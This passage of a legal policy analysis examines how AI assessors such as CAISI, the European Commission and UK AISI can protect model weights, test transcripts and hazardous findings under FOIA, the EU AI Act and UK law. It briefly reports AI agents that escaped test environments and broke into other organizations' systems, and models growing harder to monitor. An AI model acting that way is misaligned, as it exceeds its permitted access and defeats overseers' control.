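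The second gap is probably a concern for AI developers too. If someone harmed by a chatbot sued the developer and subpoenaed CAISI's test transcripts, CAISI could ask the court to limit who sees them. But it could not rely on a FOIA exemption, and its promise of secrecy to the developer would not bind the judge.

### The dispute over trading code

The closest precedent for giving a government agency model weights is a dispute over the source code of automated trading systems, which determines when a firm's computers buy and sell. Like weights, this code is very valuable to rivals, and a thief can copy it in seconds.

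In late 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required trading firms to keep a repository of their code, with a history of who had changed it and why. CFTC staff could have inspected the repository under the agency's general recordkeeping rule, without a subpoena. At the meeting on the proposal, Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo asked whether code was really equivalent to books and records of past activity, according to a summary by DSG (2015). Unlike a ledger of past trades, a firm's code could let a rival make the same trades as the firm in the future.

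The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) recounts that many firms objected to the proposal. Some warned that hackers could steal code from government servers. Several wanted the CFTC to use a subpoena whenever it sought code. Others doubted that its staff could understand the code, or that the code would explain a market disruption without logs of what the system had done. Supporters included Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The Managed Funds Association, a hedge-fund lobby, was willing to preserve code for investigators but opposed a repository.

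The CFTC replied that it had never wanted routine copies and that some firms had misread the proposal, but it revised the proposal in November 2016. To obtain code, staff would need a subpoena, typically for suspected violations, or a "special call", for oversight work such as studying a sudden crash. The commissioners would have to approve either one. Firms would keep their code for five years, along with any change records and activity logs they already produced. Staff could inspect the material at the firm's premises, receive it on secure storage media or computers without a network connection, or move it to CFTC systems with controlled access. The CFTC also pointed to existing secrecy laws, including the Trade Secrets Act.

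The commissioners voted 2 to 1 to publish the new version, according to FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association. Commissioner Giancarlo voted against it and explained why in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016). He wrote that a subpoena lets the owner contest what the government takes, when and how, while a special call adds only an internal vote. A subpoena also needed a vote, so he did not think a special call would be faster. He also noted that the proposal did not stop oversight staff from passing code to enforcement staff.

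His most useful complaint for AI developers was that the CFTC had put its safeguards in its explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. The explanation said staff might choose to inspect code on site or use offline computers, but the rule required neither, and it did not require the CFTC to return the code. The undefined "appropriate" protections in Executive Order 14409 have a similar weakness.

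The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 by a vote of 3 to 2, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). The agency instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), the CFTC said it would not pursue proposals to make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Those proposals never took effect, so we don't know whether the CFTC would have kept the code safe.

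### The House bill on subpoenas

Some members of Congress worried that the SEC would copy the CFTC's idea. In February 2018 the House voted 271 to 145 for a package of financial bills that would have barred the SEC from compelling anyone to produce source code without first issuing a subpoena. The Congressional Record's *TRID Improvement Act of 2017* (2018) also covers "similar intellectual property that forms the basis for design of the source code". An earlier draft, U.S. Congress' *Protection of Source Code Act* (2018), extended further, to material that "provides insight to" the code, which might have included activity logs.

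Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, called source code the "crown jewels" of trading firms and said giving it to the government would expose the firms to hackers (Yang, 2018, *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code*). A few months earlier, the SEC had disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its filing system, in 2016. The Consumer Federation of America warned in *Vote NO on H.R. 3978, the "TRID Improvement Act"* (2018) that the bill would weaken examinations and slow the SEC's response to another flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices that can be over in minutes.

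It is unclear how much the bill would have changed. House Republicans said it only codified what the SEC generally did already (Bloomberg, *House Approves Bill That Makes It Harder for SEC to Obtain Trading*). But the law firm Proskauer expected it to stop staff from getting code through examination requests, or early in an investigation before they had authority to issue subpoenas (*US House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability to Obtain Algorithmic*). Both may be right if examiners could ask for code but seldom did. Senator David Perdue introduced a *Protection of Source Code Act* that December, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2019.

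### What an AI assessor could borrow

The safeguards Giancarlo wanted in the rule do not require a power to compel. A contract between a developer and a voluntary assessor could require the assessor to work on the developer's premises or on offline computers, return or delete everything afterwards, and get a senior official's approval before accessing the weights. On-site work may suit weights even better than code. An examiner can learn a lot by reading code, but assessors learn about a model mainly by running it, which they can do on the developer's machines.

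The right to insist on a subpoena would not apply to CAISI, because it limits a power to demand records that CAISI lacks. Developers have a stronger protection with CAISI because they can refuse its requests, or set terms first and stop cooperating if it breaks them. That freedom also leaves CAISI in a weaker position than the SEC. When some investment advisers let SEC examiners read records on site but not copy them, the SEC could have used its legal powers to demand more. CAISI would have to accept such terms or go without the records, so a reputation for keeping secrets matters more to it than to the SEC.

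A voluntary arrangement can leave a developer worse off than a subpoena would if the government applies informal pressure. A company that remembers the suspension imposed on Anthropic might hand over more than it wants to, with no formal demand to challenge in court. Giancarlo objected that the special call gives the owner no say, and the same objection could apply here.

A voluntary assessor also cannot require a developer to preserve anything. Regulation AT would have made firms keep old code for five years so that the CFTC could investigate after something went wrong. If a model causes harm a year after CAISI tests it, investigators will want the exact version CAISI tested, along with its safety filters and logs. The developer may have deleted these by then unless its agreement with CAISI required it to keep them.

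## When freedom-of-information law protects an assessor's records and when it does not

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a rival company or a foreign citizen, ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The FDA has secrecy rules written for the companies it regulates, but CAISI has nothing similar, so FOIA's general exemptions determine most of what outsiders can read in its files. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are correct, a FOIA request is one of the few ways left to see the results.

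Suppose a journalist asks CAISI for all its records on the evaluation of one unreleased model. CAISI finds five: its agreement with the developer, a memo from the developer describing the model's architecture, test transcripts, a table of scores, and an internal email in which two evaluators argue about whether the scores are reliable.

### Which records a request can reach

FOIA applies only to "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a magazine publisher had asked the department for copies of court decisions in tax cases, and the department objected that the courts had written them. The Supreme Court held that material is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Control normally means that the agency received the material in the course of its official work. Who wrote the material doesn't matter, so the developer's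 memo becomes an agency record as soon as CAISI has a copy.

An agency's right to demand a document does not by itself make the document an agency record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a government-funded study of diabetes treatments. The government could have demanded the data from the researchers but never had, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. The same rule applies when evaluators test a model on the developer's servers. If they examine the model's internal states there and take away only a score, a journalist can ask for the score but not for the internal states.

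This protection has limits. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington treated data tapes held by a contractor as agency records because the agency had closely directed the research. A court might also treat logs on a developer's servers as agency records if CAISI ran the locked area that held them and could use them as it liked. Keeping few records also leaves less to check for an inspector general or a later evaluator who doubts the score.

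### How a developer can object

An agency is supposed to answer a request within 20 working days, but many take far longer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the government received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, and its backlog also reached a record.

Before CAISI releases a developer's information, it has to warn the developer. President Reagan imposed this duty on federal agencies in Executive Order 12600 of 1987, and the Commerce Department's own rules (15 CFR 4.9) apply it to CAISI:

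1. The developer marks the information it considers confidential, when it submits it or soon afterwards.
2. If someone requests that information and Commerce thinks it may have to release it, Commerce notifies the developer. It also does so for unmarked information if it has reason to think that Exemption 4 might apply.
3. The developer can object in writing and has to explain why the information is confidential. If it misses the deadline, Commerce assumes that it has no objection.
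4. If Commerce rejects the objection, it explains why and tells the developer when it will release the information. The developer can use the time in between to go to court.

An unmarked document is therefore safer here than at the SEC, but a developer would still be unwise to rely on a FOIA officer to recognize that a description of training data is valuable.

The developer's lawsuit is called a reverse-FOIA suit. It rests on *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), which also settled when a regulation can authorize disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act. Chrysler sued to stop a defense agency from releasing reports about how many women and minorities the company employed. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to, so a company cannot use FOIA itself to block a release. A company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act either, because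 that is a criminal law. But it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful agency decisions, including decisions to release records in violation of the Trade Secrets Act.

The appeals court in Washington later held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. So if the developer's memo falls under that exemption, CAISI can't choose to release it to the journalist unless another law authorizes the release. The judge in a reverse-FOIA suit normally looks only at what the agency had when it decided, so the developer has to put its whole case into the written objection.

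None of this does much to protect a hazardous finding. The developer may get no warning before CAISI releases details of a bypass that its own staff discovered, and the people whom the release would endanger have no right to a warning.

If CAISI refuses to release records, the journalist can sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, and CAISI has to prove that an exemption applies. It usually does this with a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. CAISI also has to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, quoting earlier cases, described the exception as non-exempt material that is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material.

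When separating the parts of a transcript that can be released from those that can't, a redactor has to consider the evaluator's questions as well as the model's answers. For example, if a strange wording led the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, removing only the answer would still publish the method for getting it out of the model. But the other 200 pages of the transcript may consist of polite refusals, which would be hard to justify withholding.

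### What Exemption 4 protects

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, including a company, and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, courts disagreed more about what "confidential" means than about who had supplied the information.

In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the appeals court in Washington said that information was confidential if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The same court relaxed this test for voluntary submissions in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), holding that they were confidential if the submitter did not customarily release such information to the public. In that case, an organization of nuclear power companies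 had been giving the regulator reports about safety incidents at their plants, on condition that it keep them secret. A developer that shares safety information with CAISI is in a similar position.

The Supreme Court dropped the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps every year. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because they found too little evidence that stores would suffer substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 3, holding that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

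The words "at least" left open what happens when the government gives no assurance. The Court did not have to decide that, because the stores had received one. The question mattered in 2020, when a federal judge ordered the Small Business Administration to release the names and loan amounts of pandemic-relief borrowers. The application form had warned them that the agency would release such details to people who asked. A developer should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it hands anything over. CAISI's agreements may well contain one, but their text is secret.

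Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it can reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, unless the law prohibits disclosure. Two federal judges disagreed in 2019 about what this adds to Exemption 4. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection*, the judge required evidence of harm to the submitter's business, which brings back part of the old test. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, the judge thought the loss of confidentiality was enough. An agency could probably withhold the architecture memo under either reading. It might be able to withhold a developer's embarrassing but commercially worthless remark about its own model only under the second.

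Exemption 4 protects commercial confidentiality, so danger to the public does not count as a harm under it. The information must also be commercial in itself. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about companies that supplied a drug for executions, the appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would hurt a business. Information about a flaw in a model's safeguards might therefore not qualify for the exemption, even if the developer itself found the flaw and reported it to CAISI.

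### Why the assessor's own findings are exposed

A more basic problem is that CAISI does not obtain its own findings from anyone. The leading case is *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010). During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve made emergency loans to banks, and the news company Bloomberg asked for the banks' names and the loan amounts. The Federal Reserve claimed Exemption 4 and warned that releasing the information might cause runs on the banks. The federal appeals court in New York ordered the release. It reasoned that the government had not obtained the fact of a loan from the borrowing bank, because the loan did not exist until a Federal Reserve Bank decided to make it.

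A score on a chemistry test is similar, because it did not exist until CAISI ran the test and the developer may not know it. The same is true of a bypass that CAISI's staff invented.

Transcripts are harder to classify, because the developer's model wrote part of the text. The developer could argue that CAISI obtained the model's answers from it indirectly, and courts let agencies withhold the parts of their own reports that would reveal what a company submitted. The journalist could reply that the answers, like the loans, didn't exist until an official acted. Both arguments are reasonable, and a judge in Washington would not have to follow a decision from New York.

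The gap can even expose a developer's trade secrets. If CAISI worked out a model's width from its log-probabilities, a court could treat that figure as CAISI's own work. The Trade Secrets Act covers secrets that an official learns through an examination, but it allows disclosures that the law authorizes, and FOIA authorizes the release of anything outside its exemptions.

### Other exemptions that might apply

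Before 2011, an agency like CAISI could have tried to withhold records under Exemption 2, which covers an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". Courts in Washington, D.C., had stretched it to cover internal material that would help people break the law or evade regulations. Then Glen Milner asked the Navy for maps and data showing how far the effects of an explosion at a weapons depot on Puget Sound would reach. The Navy refused because an attacker might use them to choose a target. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 against the Navy. It said that "personnel" rules are about employee matters, such as hiring or parking, and so do not include explosives data.

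The decision removed the exemption that best fitted dangerous but unclassified information. It also left CAISI's unpublished test questions open to disclosure. Exemption 4 probably covers them if a contractor wrote them as a commercial product, but probably not if CAISI's staff did. The Court suggested that agencies could classify sensitive material, ask Congress for a new statute, or see whether Exemption 7 applied. Later that year, Congress passed a statute that lets the Defense Department withhold some information about explosives and other critical infrastructure. It has not passed one for AI evaluations.

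**Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. It would protect a transcript that an authorized official had classified, but CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so much of its output initially lacks this protection.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either require secrecy or set particular criteria for withholding information. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 by number. The Department of Justice keeps a list of accepted statutes, including one about visa records. Another statute protects some records about laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

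A record's protection depends heavily on which agency holds it. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold any information about its activities, classified or not. Intelligence agencies can also rely on a statute that protects their sources and methods. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about a letter from two senators, the court asked essentially the same question under that statute as under Exemption 1, according to the Department of Justice's summary. A dangerous transcript would therefore be fairly safe from disclosure in the NSA's files. But if CAISI made a transcript and kept an unclassified copy, sending another copy to the NSA would not bring CAISI's copy under the NSA's statute.

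For CAISI, the most promising statute is probably the one on cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. Part (A) of 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7) prohibits the release of confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtained from the company. Part (B) lets the laboratory's director exempt results of the joint research from FOIA for up to five years after they are developed, if they would be trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the company.

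The "if" in part (B) avoids the *Bloomberg* problem because it lets CAISI treat its own results as though the developer had supplied them. A test score or the calculated width of a model could qualify. But the information still has to be commercial, so a prompt that gets chemical-weapons advice out of many companies' models might not qualify. The director also chooses whether to protect the results, and a later director might decide differently. Five years of protection is ample for a flaw that the developer fixes within a month, but too short for instructions for making a nerve agent, which will be just as dangerous afterwards.

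It is also unclear whether CAISI's agreements with the five developers fall under this statute. An agency can work with a company under other kinds of agreement, to which part (B) may not apply. A developer could settle this by asking for an agreement that cites the statute and commits the director to using it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) requires agencies to withhold any cyber threat indicator or defensive measure that a company shares with the government under the act. Indicators include methods of defeating a security control, so the act would probably apply if a developer told the government how its model had broken into a test network. It is less likely to apply if the model gave advice about chemical weapons, because a security control protects computers and data. The act covers only information that the government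 receives, so it too excludes CAISI's own discoveries.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) recounts that CISA 2015 expired on September 30, 2025, was restored after a six-week gap, and then continued through short extensions. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported on November 2 that the act would expire again on December 11, 2026. Thirty-five business groups wanted Congress to renew it for 10 years through the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill included that renewal, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee is responsible for the act, wanted new limits on the agency CISA in return for his support. Information that a company shares before the act expires stays protected, but companies cannot count on the act to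 protect what they share during a gap.

**Exemption 5** covers internal government documents that the agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. Its deliberative-process privilege protects advice and discussion that come before a decision, such as the evaluators' email, for up to 25 years. The privilege usually doesn't protect facts or final decisions, such as a final table of scores. The exemption covers only communications within the government and with some of its consultants. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to tribes that had written to the department in their own interest. CAISI's emails to the developer about the test results would probably fall outside the exemption for the same reason.

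**Exemption 7(F)** is the closest fit for a hazardous finding because it covers records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. But the government must have compiled the records for law enforcement purposes, a phrase that courts read fairly broadly. In 2014, the appeals court in Washington allowed a border agency to withhold maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Rio Grande failed, because preventing an attack on a dam is a law enforcement purpose. CAISI could say that it tests models to prevent attacks with chemical weapons, but it would then have to explain why a voluntary test by a standards institute counts as law enforcement, which is much harder to argue than the border agency's case.

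### What the journalist would receive

These rules would probably divide the five records as follows:

| Record | Likely exemption | What CAISI might have to release |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | Exemption 4 for commercial details that the developer supplied | Much of the text, since CAISI is a party to it and presumably helped to write it |
| Architecture memo | Exemption 4, especially if CAISI promised confidentiality | Little or nothing beyond its existence, date and title |
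| Test transcripts | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 3 if the cooperative research statute applies; Exemption 4 for passages that reveal what the developer submitted | Harmless passages in any case; dangerous ones too if none of these applies |
| Table of scores | Exemption 3 for up to five years, if the cooperative research statute applies | The whole table if it doesn't |
| Internal email | Exemption 5 | Facts that CAISI can separate from the evaluators' opinions |

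The transcripts might help someone hurt people, yet unless someone classifies them, they have the weakest protection, while the memo, which mainly interests competitors, has the strongest. A judge would no doubt look hard for a reason to withhold nerve-agent instructions, and the government can classify a document even after someone requests it, although a senior official has to direct this for each document. CAISI therefore probably won't have to release such instructions. It seems more likely that a hurried FOIA officer will miss a dangerous passage, or that officials will classify far more than they need to because they don't trust the other exemptions.

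### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The first big test of these exemptions in AI oversight concerns the White House's rules rather than test results. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers six kinds of record. Three concern the voluntary framework for testing AI models before release under Executive Order 14409: its text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The other three concern the terms, companies and legal authority behind GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

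Protect Democracy also asked for expedited processing. According to its *Complaint* (2026), ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of its limited resources, and the Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not reply within the 10 days allowed for a decision on expediting. The science office asked Protect Democracy to send its request another way. ONCD's explanation is plausible, since the office reported a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Protect Democracy sued on September 1 (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064).

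Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose much of their value if they came late, because Congress would soon decide whether to renew CISA 2015, which protects the information-sharing in GOLD EAGLE, and new models were going through the framework every few weeks. It also argued that the framework was unclassified, because the executive order classifies only the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and the White House had shown the framework to selected companies. The nonprofit said it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. An unnamed White House official had told the news outlet Axios that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

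The two sides reached an agreement in September, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that a joint filing on September 15 narrowed the request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
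- documents that identify the "trusted partners" who get models early
- records that identify the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE

On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter and its Vaughn index gives three groups:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
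| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026, naming trusted partners for a covered model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government bases its Exemption 3 claims on a statute, CISA 2015. Under Exemption 5, it invokes the deliberative-process, attorney-client and presidential-communications privileges. The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

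The claim for withholding the draft order looks strong because the document is a draft and includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The draft is also the only record the government identified as showing its legal authority, though it is dated nine days before the president signed the final order.

The claims for withholding the framework look weaker. The government may have classified all or part of it since August, or the official who spoke to Axios may have been careless, but the government will have to explain why its position differs from the official's account. CISA 2015 protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it probably does not cover rules the government wrote. The deliberative-process privilege does not normally cover a final policy either. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation,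 who filed his own request, argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. That goes too far, because the presidential-communications privilege can protect final documents, including copies in an agency's files. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had already circulated it widely and was using it as policy.

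The messages about trusted partners raise the *Bloomberg* problem. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. A customer list is ordinary commercial information, and its owner would usually keep it private. But the messages show which customers the government decided to clear. The Federal Reserve also learned its borrowers' names from the banks' loan requests, and it still had to release the names. The government could answer that it cannot reveal its choices without also revealing part of the customer lists.

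If the government wins the right to withhold the messages, developers can be more confident that it will protect business information they give it under the framework. But if it wins the right to withhold the framework itself, companies outside the process may be unable to find out what confidentiality they would get by joining. The seven-page document is the obvious place to define the protections that the executive order left vague. The only public hints about those protections are press reports, cited by Protect Democracy, that the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log access to it.

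Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. If the dispute continues, the judge can read the 60 pages in private and order the government to release any parts that are not exempt.

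## Secrecy rules for AI assessors in the EU, the UK and American states

The European Union has a secrecy rule written for AI oversight, which CAISI lacks. It needs one because the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access to a model, so the developer cannot simply refuse until it gets better terms. Britain's assessor works by agreement with developers and relies on older, general secrecy laws. The American states that regulate advanced AI mostly collect reports from developers and don't test models themselves.

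### What the European Commission can demand

Under the AI Act, the Commission can start by asking for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* entitles it to the documentation that the act makes developers draw up, and to any other information it needs to check whether they comply. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission's AI Office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

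The detailed rules came in July 2026 and are more ambitious. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to model weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while someone is using it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues describe.

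The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in a formal decision. A developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts, but suing does not automatically suspend the request. The regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission would receive a copy of the weights or work with them on the developer's machines, so each decision would have to settle that.

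The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that could read the logs would learn the test questions and might train its next model on them. But a developer also needs logs to notice that someone is using a stolen password or copying the weights, and without them it would struggle to show who had taken weights that later turned up elsewhere. Sealed logs that the developer could open only after a suspected leak might satisfy both sides, but the regulation does not mention them.

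### The information requests since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Makers of the most advanced models had to explain their cybersecurity and physical security, including how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, and fines for breaking the act's rules can reach 3 percent of annual turnover.

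By November the companies had replied and the Commission was studying their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On November 6 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

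The Commission therefore probably holds descriptions of how several leading developers protect their weights, and may soon hold detailed accounts of how two of them lost control of their agents. A spy choosing which company to attack might find these files more useful than any test score. Developers have to send such documents through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission says ensures their confidentiality. That protects the documents on the way to Brussels, but afterwards their safety depends on the Commission's own security.

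The Commission's powers before a model's release are less clear. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, argue that it does not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can enforce the act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes both sides and reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. If the lawmakers are right, the Commission would have to ask developers for voluntary access to most unreleased models, much as CAISI does. A developer that agreed would want the act's confidentiality rules written into the agreement, in case they didn't apply automatically.

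### What the Commission must do with the information

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the act to keep the information they obtain confidential. Recital 167, which explains the article's purpose, lists the interests they have to protect, including trade secrets and confidential business information as well as "public and national security interests".

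Article 78 covers information that officials obtain "in carrying out their tasks", and does not say from whom. An official who gets nerve-agent instructions out of a model during a test has arguably obtained them in carrying out those tasks, so the rule would protect them. The EU's courts could read "obtained" more narrowly, but the article is still a much better starting point for protecting hazardous findings than the American Exemption 4, which leaves out information an agency created itself, as the *Bloomberg* case showed.

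Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. The FDA never returns a company's records, and Executive Order 14409 has no deletion rule, so developers would probably prefer the European terms.

The deletion may come late, however. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to fine a developer for an infringement, and most steps in an investigation restart that period, normally up to a maximum of 10 years. The Commission could argue that it needs its evidence until then. This would be reasonable for test transcripts but alarming for a copy of the weights, and the regulation sets no separate deadline for deleting weights. The law also doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity, so a developer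 can't tell in advance what kind of attacker the Commission's systems could withstand.

The outside experts have the same duties to secure and delete data, and must also observe the professional secrecy that the EU's treaty imposes on officials. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security procedures and review any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. If the expert fails to protect confidential information, the Commission may end the appointment. The regulation invites developers to object to an expert only on grounds of expertise, independence or ability to do the work properly. A developer that thinks an expert's computers are insecure can tell the Commission but has no formal right to object on that ground.

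### What a rival's lawyers could read

If the European Commission accuses a developer of breaking the rules, the developer has a right to see the evidence. Some of it may contain another company's secrets, so the Commission gives the developer only redacted copies of the documents that support the accusation. A small number of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file unredacted. They sign terms that forbid them to pass anything on or use it for other purposes, and the Commission can make them read the file on its premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

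Suppose the Commission's file on developer A includes a memo in which developer B explains how it filters its training data. The Commission can tell B to mark the secrets in the memo and supply a redacted copy. If B doesn't, the Commission may treat the memo as containing no secrets. If B claims secrecy and the Commission disagrees, B has one week to object, and the Commission can then set a date for disclosure at least a week away.

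The lawyers cannot see the Commission's internal documents, which would probably keep many hazardous findings out of their hands. But the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If it accuses a developer of releasing a model with weak safeguards, the most convincing evidence could be a working method of bypassing them.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to the documents of the EU's main institutions. It covers documents an institution received as well as those it wrote, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* explains. So the journalist who asked CAISI for its evaluation records could ask the Commission for similar records.

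The exception for commercial interests would cover the architecture memo. Another exception, which protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, might cover the table of scores while the Commission was still investigating. Both exceptions give way to an overriding public interest in disclosure. The journalist could argue that people ought to know how a model they use every day did on a safety test. Such arguments rarely succeed, as the title of *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (2020) suggests.

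To withhold a dangerous transcript, the Commission would rely on the public security exception. Better Regulation's *Article 4 Exceptions* reprints the rule that institutions "shall refuse" access if disclosure would undermine the protection of public security. This exception has no public-interest override, and it applies regardless of who wrote the document or whether it is commercial. Courts also defer to the institution's judgment. José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader, sued for the documents behind the EU's decision to put him on its terrorist list, and lost. Statewatch's *Case Law Summary* quotes the ruling, which limits judges to checking the procedure, the reasons and the facts, and whether there was a manifest error or misuse of powers.

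The Commission still has to release the harmless parts of a document, and the exceptions normally last no more than 30 years. They can last longer for commercial interests, privacy and certain classified documents. Instructions for making a nerve agent will still be dangerous after 30 years, so the Commission would be wise to classify them.

### The UK

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It can't compel a developer to hand over anything, and no British law requires it to delete a developer's secrets after a test. Its agreements with developers have to cover both access and deletion.

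The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the department, and therefore to UK AISI's files. It can cover conversations with an AI model. In March 2025 the department gave *New Scientist*, under the act, records of its minister Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts and the responses. Several exemptions could let the department withhold a more dangerous conversation. Some are absolute, while others require the department to weigh the public interest in secrecy against that in disclosure.

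| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test? | Could it cover UK AISI's own findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information that the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies supplied, or that relates to them | No | Yes, if one of those bodies took part in the work |
| 24 | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes | Yes |
| 38 | Information likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Yes | Yes |
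| 41 | Information from someone else, if that person or another could sue over its release as a breach of confidence | No, but the law of confidence has a similar test of its own | No |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm anyone's commercial interests | Yes | Sometimes, for example if a low safety score would cost the developer customers |

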